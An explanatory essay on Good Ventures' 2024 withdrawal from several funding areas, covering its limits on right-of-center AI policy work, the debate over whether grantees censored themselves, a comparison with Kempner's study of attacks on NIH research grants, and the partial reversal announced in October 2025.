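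The two American examples came from a commenter in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, who described the Niskanen Center as centrist "with a libertarian bent". People from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, founded it. The Nolan Center is a better example because its parent organisation runs CPAC, a well-known conservative conference. The commenter acknowledged that most other groups in the same criminal justice programme appeared to lean left, but thought Open Philanthropy should do more cross-party grantmaking.

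The Nolan Center grant shows that Open Philanthropy was once willing to recommend money for an openly conservative organisation. But it came at least two years before Moskovitz and Tuna took a larger part in Open Philanthropy's decisions, so it cannot show what they would accept afterwards. The three policy grants refute Habryka's sentence as he wrote it, but none of them shows whether an American conservative group could get Good Ventures' money for AI policy after June 2024.

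### The chatbot search

Habryka also tried to check the grants by giving GPT-o1-preview, an OpenAI model, a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's grants since January 2024 and asking whether any had gone to a right-of-center political think tank or organisation in the United States. It answered that none appeared to have.

Jeff Kaufman suspected that the model did not classify the grants as political, and asked Habryka to run the same search for the left. The model labelled 11 of 151 grants, about 7%, as left-of-center policy work. They included grants to two groups campaigning for more housing, a trade association for plant-based food, a Harvard animal law clinic and the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

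Kaufman replied that the housing groups were not very left or right. He accepted that animal welfare and global health attract people on the left, but said the argument wasn't about that. Habryka agreed that the answer was not great, and thought a closer look at the AI grants would show that some leaned left.

None of the 11 grants was for AI, so by the model's standard Open Philanthropy had funded no left-of-center AI policy work either. That would be as consistent with a nonpartisan programme as with Habryka's claim.

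The spreadsheet was a poor test in any case, because it listed only successful grants. It would look the same whether no conservative group had applied or several had and Good Ventures had ruled them all out. It was also incomplete. The model calculated that the grants totaled about $162 million, roughly a quarter of what Open Philanthropy directed that year, and all 11 grants it picked out dated from January to June. The spreadsheet may therefore have included few grants from the months after the exit. Habryka noted that less than a year had passed since the change, so counterexamples might be scarce even if he was wrong.

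### What Muehlhauser confirmed

Muehlhauser's comments from November 2024 are much better evidence, because Good Ventures had directly told his team about the limit. He had an interest in reassuring applicants, but he confirmed a fact that was awkward for his employer.

In his original post, he argued that reducing catastrophic risks from AI through public policy was not inherently liberal or conservative. He wrote that almost all the American work his team funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan and dealt with policymakers from both parties. But he said most people working on AI policy were personally left of center and had more contacts on that side, so he considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected. He added that his organisation regularly recommended right-of-center projects to several funders.

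Jason asked why that sentence didn't mention Good Ventures. Muehlhauser explained that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said the boundary was fuzzy and could move, but was "pretty far from" the ban Habryka had described. Someone asked which kinds he meant and got no answer in the thread.

So a political limit did exist, as Habryka said, but it was narrower than he claimed. In October 2025, Berger wrote that Good Ventures would now consider "a wider range" of right-of-center AI policy work, which also fits a partial limit better than a complete ban.

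Without knowing which "kinds" the limit covered, a conservative group could not tell whether Good Ventures would fund it. Muehlhauser might have used "advocacy" to mean lobbying, in which case Good Ventures would still pay a conservative think tank for research, or he might equally have used it loosely to mean all policy work. If Todd was right to list many Republican-leaning think tanks, the limit affected whole organisations as well as particular campaigns.

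Some descriptions of the policy also left out the qualification. Habryka's LessWrong list of closed areas included "anything that is politically right-leaning". The page for *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* links to Muehlhauser's comment as a statement about Good Ventures "not funding right of center work", without the words "some kinds". Someone who saw only the link could have concluded that Muehlhauser had confirmed the ban, when he had denied it.

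### Could other donors replace Good Ventures?

Muehlhauser did not think the limit should change many people's plans. He said his team had been looking for right-of-center policy projects for years and had found only a few that seemed good enough at reducing catastrophic risk. The donors he advised had millions of dollars available for such work, "maybe tens of millions", he said. He encouraged people who wanted to start or expand a right-of-center group to apply.

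Habryka answered that these donors rejected most of what Open Philanthropy sent them, so losing access to Good Ventures still meant much less funding and gave founders a strong reason to avoid the political right. Muehlhauser replied that his team had "consistently been able to help such work find funding".

Both could be right about the donors, because a project needs only one or two of them to say yes. Suppose Open Philanthropy recommends a conservative group to four donors, each of whom accepts 30% of recommendations and decides independently. The chance that at least one accepts is:

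- 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 76%

Each donor turns down most recommendations, yet 76% of groups get some money. With only two such donors, 51% would. The share would also be lower if the donors tended to dislike the same projects, and a group that found one willing donor might still get less than it needed. Even 76% is well below the rate at which Good Ventures used to fund the groups recommended to it, which was close to 100%, so Habryka's point about the incentive holds in a weaker form.

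Their argument over whether Good Ventures supplied 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced does not settle this. Habryka conceded that Good Ventures' share could be substantially lower in AI governance and policy, where he had much less information. But even if the exact share were known, a conservative group would not know how much money it could get from donors willing to support it. Only Muehlhauser has estimated that amount, and his range is very wide. A few million dollars would have supported only a handful of groups, while tens of millions would have been a large sum next to the $168 million that Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024.

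They also disagreed about why there were so few good proposals. Habryka thought Muehlhauser never met most of the people who could do this work, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. He knew of one or two right-of-center projects that had found money with some involvement from Open Philanthropy, but that involvement seemed to him slightly unhelpful overall. Muehlhauser asked him to send promising people to the open call for proposals. Muehlhauser guessed that in the unhelpful cases his team had not thought the project was a great opportunity, even though he counted being right-of-center in a project's favor.

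The limit could itself have reduced the number of proposals, so a shortage of them is not independent evidence that the limit did no harm. If conservatives believe that a funder will reject them, fewer will apply or start organisations, and the funder's staff will see few good applications. But the 2024 exit can't explain all of the shortage because, according to Muehlhauser, the search had been going on for years and the field had long drawn most of its people from the left.

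Todd estimated that groups Good Ventures would not fully fund faced a higher funding bar, which is some evidence against Muehlhauser's view that money was not the main constraint. But Todd was averaging over many kinds of work, and conservative policy groups may have had an easier time raising money than, for example, Lightcone.

### Was party politics the reason?

Neither Muehlhauser nor anyone from Good Ventures publicly explained the limit in these exchanges. Habryka's explanation is plausible, since Moskovitz was a major Democratic donor. According to Habryka, Moskovitz gave $24 million in support of Joe Biden in 2020. Moskovitz had also listed political influence among the scarce resources he wanted to protect.

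In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, David Mathers distinguished two motives for refusing "right-coded" work, which the term had conflated. He had no problem with Good Ventures refusing to fund ideas it thought were bad. But he wrote that it would be "a lot dodgier" if Moskovitz had no objection to the work and refused it because it might reduce his influence among Democrats. Mathers suspected something closer to the second motive, but he was guessing. He asked Habryka what right-coded work Habryka wanted Open Philanthropy to fund.

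The commenter who raised the Niskanen and Nolan grants thought the objection was to racist views in parts of the rationality community, not to conservatism in general. That reading fits Moskovitz's comments about giving people a platform, but it does not explain why Good Ventures would set a separate limit on AI policy advocacy, where a group could be conservative without any connection to those views.

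Some people in AI safety thought a partisan strategy would have been sensible anyway. One researcher on LessWrong would have given up all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding if the organization could choose which party won every presidential election, and thought it reasonable to give up some of the funding for more political influence. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy would have extremely little influence on who won. He also thought that avoiding one party while being deceptive about it would damage people's ability to trust each other. A commenter under *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* defended the focus on Democrats before the 2024 election, arguing that safety advocates had little hope of influencing Donald Trump.

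A less partisan explanation is that a prominent Democratic donor can be a liability for a conservative group, because Republicans may distrust the group's advice if they learn who pays for it. Muehlhauser wrote that some organisations have more impact when their money comes mainly or entirely from other donors, and that some prefer funders without Good Ventures' connections. His only example was policy groups outside the United States, and he did not say that this was the reason for the limit on conservative work. But it would be a good reason for Open Philanthropy to refer such work to other funders even if Moskovitz had no objection to it.

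### Would a grantee lose everything for working with Republicans?

Habryka's warning that any grantee who engaged with the right might lose all its funding was the weakest part of his original comment. Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures directly funded "lots of work" involving such engagement. Horizon's fellows and many other grantees regularly dealt with Republicans, and he expected them to do so even more now that the party had won the presidency and both houses of Congress. A policy group therefore had little reason to fear losing its grant for meeting Republican staff.

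The risk was less clear for a group that wanted to go further, for example by hiring prominent conservatives or starting an openly right-of-center advocacy project. Muehlhauser's reassurance about other donors mainly helps someone starting a new organisation, who has no Good Ventures grant to lose. An established group might get $1.6 million a year from Good Ventures and want to add a conservative project costing $200,000. Even if another donor paid the $200,000, the group could lose its existing funding if Good Ventures decided that the project made the whole organisation a poor fit.

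Habryka had said that Good Ventures treated other excluded areas this way, but his examples came from the rationality community. Neither he nor Muehlhauser described a policy group that lost its whole grant for adding a conservative project.

Conservative AI policy organisations were best placed to say whether this had happened. Rethink Priorities, Leaf and several animal charities described their losses in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, but no conservative policy group did. Such groups may not have followed the Effective Altruism Forum, and they had a reason not to tell Republicans that they had wanted money from a large Democratic donor.

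## Did grantees change their work in advance?

Some grantees probably did, but no current grantee of Good Ventures appears to have publicly described dropping a project, avoiding a venue or partner, or softening a statement to protect a grant that nobody had threatened. Nobody appears to have published a survey of grantees on the question either. The public evidence consists of one former grantee's account of his own dealings with Open Philanthropy, a few reports about unnamed organisations, and many arguments that grantees had reason to be careful.

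These three kinds of evidence deserve different weights. A grantee describing its own decision knows what it did, though it may misremember why. A colleague may know about the decision but not the reason for it. An argument from incentives, such as the example of a hypothetical group that cancels a conference once the risk to its grant passes 6.25%, gives a reason to expect changes but doesn't show that anyone made them.

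The lack of first-hand accounts proves little either way, because a group that changed its plans to keep a funder would have the same motive to keep quiet, and there would be nothing to report if a group hadn't changed its plans.

Some early changes were responses to a funding decision that the grantee already knew about, rather than attempts to anticipate one. Wild Animal Initiative planned budget cuts long before its money ran out, but it already knew that its grant would end. Changes by groups that still had their funding are harder to classify.

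### Habryka's own experience

Habryka came closest to a first-hand account in June 2024, when he explained why Lightcone had stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, its programme for additional donors. A large part of the reason was that Open Philanthropy had cut Lightcone's funding for everything except LessWrong, so Lightcone was partly responding to a loss that had already happened. But he thought years of discouragement from Open Philanthropy had a bigger effect than the cut. Some of the discouragement was explicit and some implicit, and he had mostly picked it up in casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them.

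He said he had last asked for funding about 14 months earlier, in the spring of 2023. He got a strong sense that the staff considered Lightspeed Grants and his work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund a waste of time and money. After six months of delays, they told him they would not fund any projects outside LessWrong. He had still expected to explain his plans, and they had never asked how much he needed.

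This is good evidence that hints from a funder can matter to a grantee. But the hints came from Open Philanthropy's staff before the 2024 exit. Habryka also kept working on these projects for years despite the discouragement, so his account partly describes a grantee who didn't adjust. He conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" for Open Philanthropy to leave the work to Tallinn, who was better placed to pay for it.

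The evidence about other organisations is second-hand. A LessWrong commenter, apparently Habryka, reported hearing that some groups had taken hints from Open Philanthropy. If those groups stayed out of excluded areas because of the hints, they did change their work in advance. But the commenter did not name them or say whether they had ever planned work in those areas.

### The chilling effect that Moskovitz accepted

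In the discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz wrote that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He was talking about the staff of Open Philanthropy, although out of context the quote looks like an admission that grantees were censoring themselves. He said he had not been aiming for that effect and would try to reduce it if he could.

Habryka had just said that he respected many people at Open Philanthropy but also had hard feelings about the organisation. Moskovitz replied that its employees held a range of opinions. As far as he knew, nobody had lost their job over the change, which meant that many of the people still there agreed with Habryka rather than him. Moskovitz did not work out of the office, so he trusted Habryka's reading of "their feelings and beliefs" more than his own and accepted that there was a chilling effect.

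"Empirically" is therefore a strong word for Moskovitz's evidence, which was one critic's impression of how some employees felt. He had no obvious reason to concede the point unless he found it believable, and Habryka did talk to the staff. But neither of them cited a grantee who had changed course.

Habryka thanked him and said he might send examples of chilling effects as he noticed them, if doing so wouldn't make them worse. Any examples he sent have apparently stayed private. He also predicted a "huge negative chilling effect" on people trying to think carefully about global health, though he said he knew less about the cuts there. He offered to bet on the results of a survey asking Open Philanthropy's staff how far the new policy had moved their grants from what they thought most cost-effective. Such a survey would have measured the pressure on staff directly, but nobody seems to have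 taken up the offer.

A chilling effect on staff could still influence grantees. A programme officer who expects trouble over a project may advise against it or sound unenthusiastic, as Habryka said officers did about Lightspeed Grants.

### Pressure to "stay in line"

In autumn 2024, the LessWrong commenter who had suggested counting the Republicans on a bipartisan group's staff also described a wider culture of caution. The commenter's outlook differed from Habryka's, and they thought it was good for AI safety groups to network and avoid giving offence, so they were not just repeating his complaint.

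According to the commenter, Open Philanthropy had "an intellectual monoculture" and put cultural pressure on the people around it to "stay in line". People were supposed to check with others before saying or doing anything important, and they were criticized more for acting than for failing to act. The commenter had also seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers. As the commenter understood it, Open Philanthropy did this because the people involved were too inexperienced and could do harm.

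The commenter said they saw the events but named no group that backed down. They accepted a real trade-off, because few people understood both advanced AI and policy, and thought some of the gatekeeping might have prevented harm.

Most of the datable events in the comment happened before the 2024 exit. They include the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the early public warnings of Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. The commenter suspected that neither would have happened if Bengio and Hendrycks, who leads the center, had been deeply involved with Open Philanthropy. The commenter thought they would have had to defend their plans in documents of ten pages or more, in a culture that did not encourage that kind of thinking. This is a guess, since neither man was in that position.

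The commenter also blamed Open Philanthropy for steering talented people towards testing AI models and towards responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. That push was under way in 2023 too. The commenter thought the active blocking had become less severe over time, perhaps because Open Philanthropy now saw more value in direct advocacy or because advocacy groups had found other funders. If Good Ventures' withdrawal had been the main source of the pressure, the blocking would probably have become more severe.

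The commenter agreed with Habryka that grantees now had to be people who would never say anything weird or controversial. This part of the comment best fits the period after the exit, but the commenter added no example to support it. The comment is therefore decent evidence that Open Philanthropy's wishes influenced the people around it, but weak evidence that the 2024 exit increased that influence.

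### Did criticism put a grant at risk?

A grantee could also adjust by not voicing its opinions publicly. Habryka suspected that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could endanger a grant, and he thought it crucial that people deciding how openly to speak knew this. He thought criticising Open Philanthropy was also a risk, but a much smaller one.

He gave no example, and his own case is a poor one. In June 2024 he told Moskovitz that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world", but by then he had already received the email about Lightcone's funding. His earlier criticism could have counted against him, though Moskovitz gave other reasons for leaving the rationality community.

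Moskovitz found criticism from effective altruists tiring, and he said it had made him less willing to explain his decisions. He did not threaten anyone's grant, though a nervous grantee could take his reaction as a warning. He also told Habryka that he hoped he would keep talking to the people he knew at Open Philanthropy.

Two comments from that discussion give conflicting impressions of how freely people spoke. One commenter had never seen anyone except Habryka express frustration with Moskovitz. Another, describing how the funders looked to grantees, had heard a lot of frustration with Open Philanthropy over the years, and a lot of praise. Grantees may have complained in private and held back in public, or they may have been frustrated with Open Philanthropy's staff but not with Moskovitz, whom the first commenter regarded as quite separate.

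A third person, who reported what Open Philanthropy's staff had been told about the dropped areas, posted from an anonymous account and refused to reveal any sources in order to stay anonymous. This is first-hand evidence of caution, but the writer did not claim to be a grantee. Forum users also have more ordinary reasons to be careful. One commenter knew many people who avoided posting important things there because the most upset readers tended to reply.

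The main evidence on the other side comes from Muehlhauser, who wrote that it was "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and that they very often disagreed with each other, sometimes arguing for nearly opposite policies. This makes it unlikely that Open Philanthropy generally demanded agreement. It is weaker evidence about Good Ventures, because Muehlhauser was describing what his own organisation tolerated.

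His colleague's list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees criticising AI companies had 32 links, 29 of them to posts on X. Based on the number in each post's web address, which encodes when it went up, 15 were posted before Good Ventures' announcement on 14 June 2024 and 14 after. Two of the later posts were by the Future Perfect journalists whom the colleague had included by mistake, so only 12 later posts count.

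People in Open Philanthropy's network kept criticising AI companies after the exit. The numbers can't show whether they did so more or less often than before, because the list was, by Muehlhauser's description, a convenience sample, and many of the posts cluster around a few weeks in May and September 2024. The list also includes both grantees and Open Philanthropy employees, who had no grants to lose.

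Criticism of AI companies is a poor test of whether grantees were afraid. Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker, thought the companies' safety precautions were inadequate and that grantees criticised the companies too rarely, so a grantee who attacked OpenAI was saying something he wanted to hear. A better test would be how often current grantees criticised Good Ventures or worked openly with groups it had dropped.

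The same problem affects claims that grantees toned down their warnings about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that effective altruists used milder language partly because of what people could say in polite company. Muehlhauser replied that his disagreement with Yudkowsky had more to do with how confident anyone could be about future technology. He urged people who believed superintelligence would kill everyone to say so "loudly and repeatedly".

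One reply to Muehlhauser described the opposite pressure. Its writer thought some people in effective altruism privately suspected the whole danger was nonsense and expressed moderate concern to be polite. Another sceptic replied that people had ignored his arguments but had not made him feel censored. Nobody in this exchange mentioned a grant. People may soften what they say for friends, readers or government officials as well as for funders.

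### Other reasons for groups to become more cautious

Several other changes could have made AI safety groups look more cautious in 2024. They differ in when they began and which groups they would have affected most:

| Possible cause | When changes would begin | Who would change most |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 exit | After June 2024, or slightly earlier if staff gave hints | Groups that relied on Good Ventures and had ties to an excluded area |
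| Earlier pressure from Open Philanthropy | 2023 or before | Groups close to its staff |
| The boom after ChatGPT | From late 2022 | Policy groups, whoever funded them |
| The 2024 US election | Around November 2024 | American policy groups, whoever funded them |
| New opinions about AI | Gradually | People convinced by the new evidence, whoever paid them |

The first two causes are hard to separate, as Lightcone's case shows. In 2023, a year before Good Ventures' announcement, Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone its exit grant for work outside LessWrong. A group that noticed and became more careful in early 2024 could have been reacting to Open Philanthropy's staff, to Moskovitz's growing involvement, or to both.

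Some critics saw an even earlier change. In the LessWrong discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one commenter said they had read roughly four years of Open Philanthropy's grants. Almost all the ones they thought might plausibly help with superintelligence were made before Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former leader of the organisation, left. This is one reader's judgement of which grants were useful, but it suggests a change of leadership as a possible cause. Another commenter had thought for several years that people with unusual projects wasted their effort trying to engage with effective altruism.

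OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave AI safety groups a much larger audience. Governments set up AI safety institutes and began drafting rules, and some groups could now hope to influence them. A group that hired lobbyists and stopped hosting odd conferences may have wanted officials to take it seriously. A critic of Muehlhauser thought that much of this policy work had backfired because people did it behind the scenes and often could not be honest about their motives. If so, they were hiding their motives mainly from policymakers.

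The election makes the evidence about conservative work harder to interpret. A group that hired Republicans in 2025 may have avoided them a year earlier for fear of upsetting its funder, or may simply have been responding to the change of power. The election came less than five months after the announcement, which leaves little time to see the effect of the exit alone.

Organisations also become more conventional as they grow. One commenter in the June discussion said that early effective altruist writing on wild animal welfare had carried a high risk of bad publicity. By 2024, Wild Animal Initiative looked to most outsiders like an ordinary group of wildlife scientists. Good Ventures was still funding the group when this change happened, but later ended the grant.

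Selection by the funder could produce a more cautious field even if no group changed. Suppose a funder supports ten outspoken groups and ten cautious ones, then drops five of the outspoken ones. Cautious groups now make up two thirds of its grantees, up from half. A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* thought something similar happened over time inside Open Philanthropy. In the commenter's account, donors who can't judge unusual projects hire people to do it, but they choose those people by their own taste, so the evaluators end up selecting projects that please the donors. Habryka's phrase about "the kind of person who gets the hint" describes selection at least as well as it describes grantees changing their behavior.

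### What happened when politicians attacked research grants

A better-documented case comes from American health research. In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) studied scientists whose grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had come under political attack.

In July 2003, a Republican congressman proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected his amendment by two votes. That October, members of Congress asked the NIH to justify ten grants, and a congressional employee then mistakenly sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, mostly for work on sex, drug use and HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant and withdrew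 no money.

Two to three years later, Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers by telephone, for about an hour each. She had drawn them from a random sample designed to include junior and senior scientists and different kinds of institutions. She used the interviews to write a survey, which she sent to all 162 researchers targeted in the controversy. Of these, 82 (51%) completed it.

| Reported change | Respondents |
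|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from the titles or summaries of later NIH proposals | 51% |
| Dropped studies, or chose not to renew them | 17% |
| Reframed studies to make them less politically sensitive | 7% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside the NIH | 25% |
| Changed their careers because of the controversy | 4 people |

According to Kempner's results, 17% of the researchers had eliminated entire topics. She wrote in her abstract that a quarter had, but that figure includes researchers who had reframed their studies. One researcher moved from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying sexual health in married heterosexual couples. Of the four who changed careers, two took jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research.

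The researchers who did not respond may have changed less. But even if none of them changed anything, about 42 of the 162 researchers targeted (26%) removed words and 14 (9%) dropped studies. That is still a lot, given that nobody lost a grant in the controversy.

More than half of the respondents thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only about a third thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner's explanation was that they felt safe because they had learned to write proposals that would not attract attention, often on the advice of NIH staff. About 10% felt proud to be on the list, and others felt a mixture of pride, anxiety and anger. Some said the attack had strengthened their commitment to the work, but they too censored themselves.

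Kempner had no comparison group and did not claim to prove that the controversy caused the changes. The researchers in her study were explaining decisions from years earlier, and grants they had won or lost since could have affected their memories. Three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were enthusiastic about the study, so the sample could be biased in either direction.

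Her percentages can't be applied to Good Ventures' grantees. She surveyed only people whom critics had singled out by name. Other researchers in the same fields would be a closer match for AI safety groups outside the excluded areas, which had less reason to feel targeted than the people she surveyed. But the NIH defended its researchers against outside critics, while Good Ventures itself decided to leave and withdrew funding. An AI safety group may also find it harder to disguise a project, because its programme officer often knows the people involved.

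The study still shows what to look for. Most of the scientists who adjusted kept their subject but described it differently. All but eight of the respondents had applied to the NIH again, because they thought only federal grants were large enough for their work. An AI safety group that depends heavily on one funder might likewise prefer to reword its work than to seek another funder, and outsiders could easily miss the new wording.

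### How to find out

Researchers could run a similar study of AI safety groups using public grant records and confidential interviews. They would first use the records to estimate how much each group depended on Good Ventures before June 2024. Open Philanthropy's page on Lightcone, for example, lists the amounts, the two-year term and the purpose of each part. The money for LessWrong and new projects was about 43% of Lightcone's reduced annual spending. The researchers could get other American nonprofits' budgets from tax filings.

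The next step would be to record which groups had ties to an excluded area, through their staff, events, partners or topics. Archived websites would show what each group did before and after the announcement. The people comparing the archived pages should not know how much each group depended on Good Ventures' funding, so that their expectations don't bias the comparison.

The main test would be whether dependent groups changed their work more than others with similar ties. Suppose 10% of both kinds dropped a controversial project in the year before the exit, and in the following year 25% of the dependent groups and 18% of the less dependent ones did so. The election or a general shortage of money might explain why both rates rose, and dependence would account for at most the difference of 7 percentage points.

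Even the 7-point difference could be due to chance. With 60 groups of each kind and independent results in each year, its standard error would be about 9 points. The field may be too small to detect anything but a large effect from the records.

It would also be hard to find an unaffected group for comparison. Many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees, an obvious choice, also want Good Ventures' money. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka, who built much of the fund's process, called the fund "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allowed. If its grantees were being careful because of this, the comparison would understate the effect of depending on Good Ventures.

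Venue bookings would be more concrete evidence. Lightcone Infrastructure says Lighthaven hosted more than 35 programmes and large events in a single year, and researchers could check whether groups that relied on Good Ventures stopped meeting there after June 2024. But groups might have left for other reasons. The quarrel over Manifest broke out that same month, and one critic wrote that friends regretted donating to Lightcone after learning that it was willing to rent the venue to AI companies for recruitment.

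Interviews would therefore have to establish the reasons. An interviewer could first ask which projects a group had started, dropped or renamed since 2023, and mention Good Ventures only after the group had given its own reasons. Kempner's results suggest that asking only whether people feared losing their grants would be a mistake, because those who had already adjusted might feel secure. Former employees and programme officers could describe advice that a current director would prefer not to discuss.

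Emails, draft proposals and board minutes from the time would be better evidence than memory, since the exit is now about as old as the NIH controversy was when Kempner did her interviews. The strongest evidence would be a 2024 document showing that a group dropped a project because Good Ventures might dislike it, although nobody at Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy had raised the matter. If a group that depended heavily on Good Ventures started a project with Lightcone that autumn, that would be evidence against adjustment.

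Neither Good Ventures nor Lightcone should run the study or choose who takes part, because grantees might tell either one what they thought it wanted to hear. To protect anonymity, the researchers would have to publish totals and leave out some of their best examples. The field is so small that even "a Berkeley group that cancelled a conference" could identify the organisation to many readers.

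## How far was the decision reversed, and did that undo the signal?

Good Ventures reversed part of the decision. On 1 October 2025, Berger wrote that it was now open to supporting digital minds research and would consider more AI policy work on the political right. He did not mention wild animals, invertebrates, or the rationality community. The rationality community's exclusion had given other AI safety groups the most reason to worry about their own funding.

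### The October 2025 update

Berger made the announcement in a comment on his June 2024 post about the original decision, fifteen and a half months after publishing the post. He also added a link to the comment at the top of the post.

Berger's wording was more favorable to digital minds than to the other areas. Good Ventures was "open to supporting" digital minds work that Open Philanthropy recommended, though staff were still deciding which team would handle it and whether to hold a public call for applications. For right-of-center AI policy and "a couple other smaller areas", such as futurism and macrostrategy (research on humanity's long-term course), Good Ventures was only open to considering a wider range of recommendations. It would judge these proposals case by case for now, and Berger hoped to have clearer limits to share later.

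He gave only examples of the smaller areas, so a subject he left out was not necessarily one Good Ventures still refused to fund. But the rationality community was the best-known exclusion in AI safety, and he would have had good reason to mention it if the policy had changed. In his fundraising appeal that winter, Habryka still told donors that political or institutional constraints kept most large funders from supporting Lightcone.

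Berger did not think any of this was "a huge update" in practice, because Open Philanthropy increasingly worked with other donors and expected to find money for the most promising projects anyway. That is a fair point about new projects, but the change could matter more to an organisation that already had a Good Ventures grant. If Habryka was right that a group working in an excluded area could lose its other funding, a grantee could now add a digital minds project with much less risk.

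### What followed in the reopened areas

Digital minds research had found other funders before Good Ventures returned. In May 2025, *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities* announced fellowships and project grants from a consortium of Longview Philanthropy (which advises major donors), the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures (a Swiss nonprofit). The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* described the announcement as the first large-scale funding call specifically for this field.

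Longview Philanthropy held another round in 2026, with a deadline of 24 July. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered typical project grants of $50,000 to $2 million and research fellowships of up to $150,000 a year. It does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving as a funder, so it is not evidence that the October update led to grants. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have opened its own call on digital minds or announced a Good Ventures grant on the subject.

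Longview's work may help explain why Good Ventures felt able to return. In 2024 Moskovitz had wanted another funder to take on the intellectual and communications work, and he worried that talk of conscious machines would confuse people about the dangers of AI. In its call, Longview offered money for public education, opinion tracking and a roster of experts. It warned that too much sympathy for AI models could block steps to reduce risks, and it favoured applicants who understood how the two subjects interact. Much of what Longview wanted was the same as in 2025, according to *New Round of Digital Minds Funding Opportunities at Longview* (2026). Good Ventures has not publicly said why it changed its mind, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

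What changed for conservative AI policy work is less clear. In 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, to build a public policy team in Washington. Its job advertisements mentioned the "political coalitions necessary to ensure beneficial AI outcomes". Both steps suggest more interest in politics, but neither shows which conservative projects Good Ventures would fund. No call for proposals or public grant clearly shows what resulted from the new openness to macrostrategy either.

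### Moskovitz and Lightcone's new platform

In July 2026 Habryka launched *Lightcone Commons*, a platform through which donors can share the work and cost of making grants. His tentative list of donors for the first round included about $5 million from Moskovitz personally, rather than from Good Ventures. Moskovitz would give $10 million over the first year if the round went well.

Moskovitz's share could have determined the size of the round. Tallinn had offered $10 million on condition that other donors gave $10 million too. Excluding Moskovitz, the other donors on the list gave about $9.3 million in total, although two of those amounts were minimums.

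On the platform, evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. The evaluators include Habryka, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Donors can follow evaluators they trust or rank projects themselves, and they see where their money would go before they commit it. No donor can block another's grant. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

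Suppose Moskovitz has $5 million in the round, Tallinn has $10 million, and both want a group to get $100,000 in total. Moskovitz pays about $33,000 and Tallinn about $67,000. If Moskovitz rejects the group, Tallinn pays the full $100,000, and the group loses nothing. Tallinn's money will run out a little sooner, so a project further down his list may lose funding instead.

This arrangement addresses some of Moskovitz's 2024 complaints. He can refuse a project without leaving it unfunded, and other named donors share responsibility for what they fund together. Critics could still connect him with Lightcone, which charges a platform fee of 3%, or up to $150,000 on $5 million, but he seems more willing to accept that connection now. The fee pays for a service, though, and does not show that Good Ventures would again consider a grant to Lightcone.

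Recommendations were due around 23 October. Donors could withdraw before the end of the round, and no public account seems to confirm how much Moskovitz finally gave.

### A new name and more donors

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explained that the new name better suited an organisation working with many donors. A coefficient multiplies the number beside it, and the organisation hopes to multiply the effect of other people's giving.

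The organisation also turned its programme areas into funds that several donors could support together. Coefficient Giving (2025) invited inquiries from people who wanted to give over $250,000 a year. In March, Berger had said the organisation typically advised donors who wanted recommendations for at least $1 million a year.

In 2025, the latest full year with available figures, donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed. This money seems to have done little to reduce AI safety groups' dependence on Good Ventures. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly for global health. One fund to reduce lead poisoning received $125 million in commitments, some from Good Ventures.

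More of the new AI safety money came through other organisations. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimated what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
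| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact | $16 million | $50 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 74% to 56%, even though its own giving more than doubles. Money from the others rises from $141 million to $780 million.

The estimates are rough. The *Bulletin* got Longview's 2026 figure by doubling the first-half increase in the total on its website. The estimates may count some money twice, and Coefficient Giving's total includes money from other donors as well as Good Ventures.

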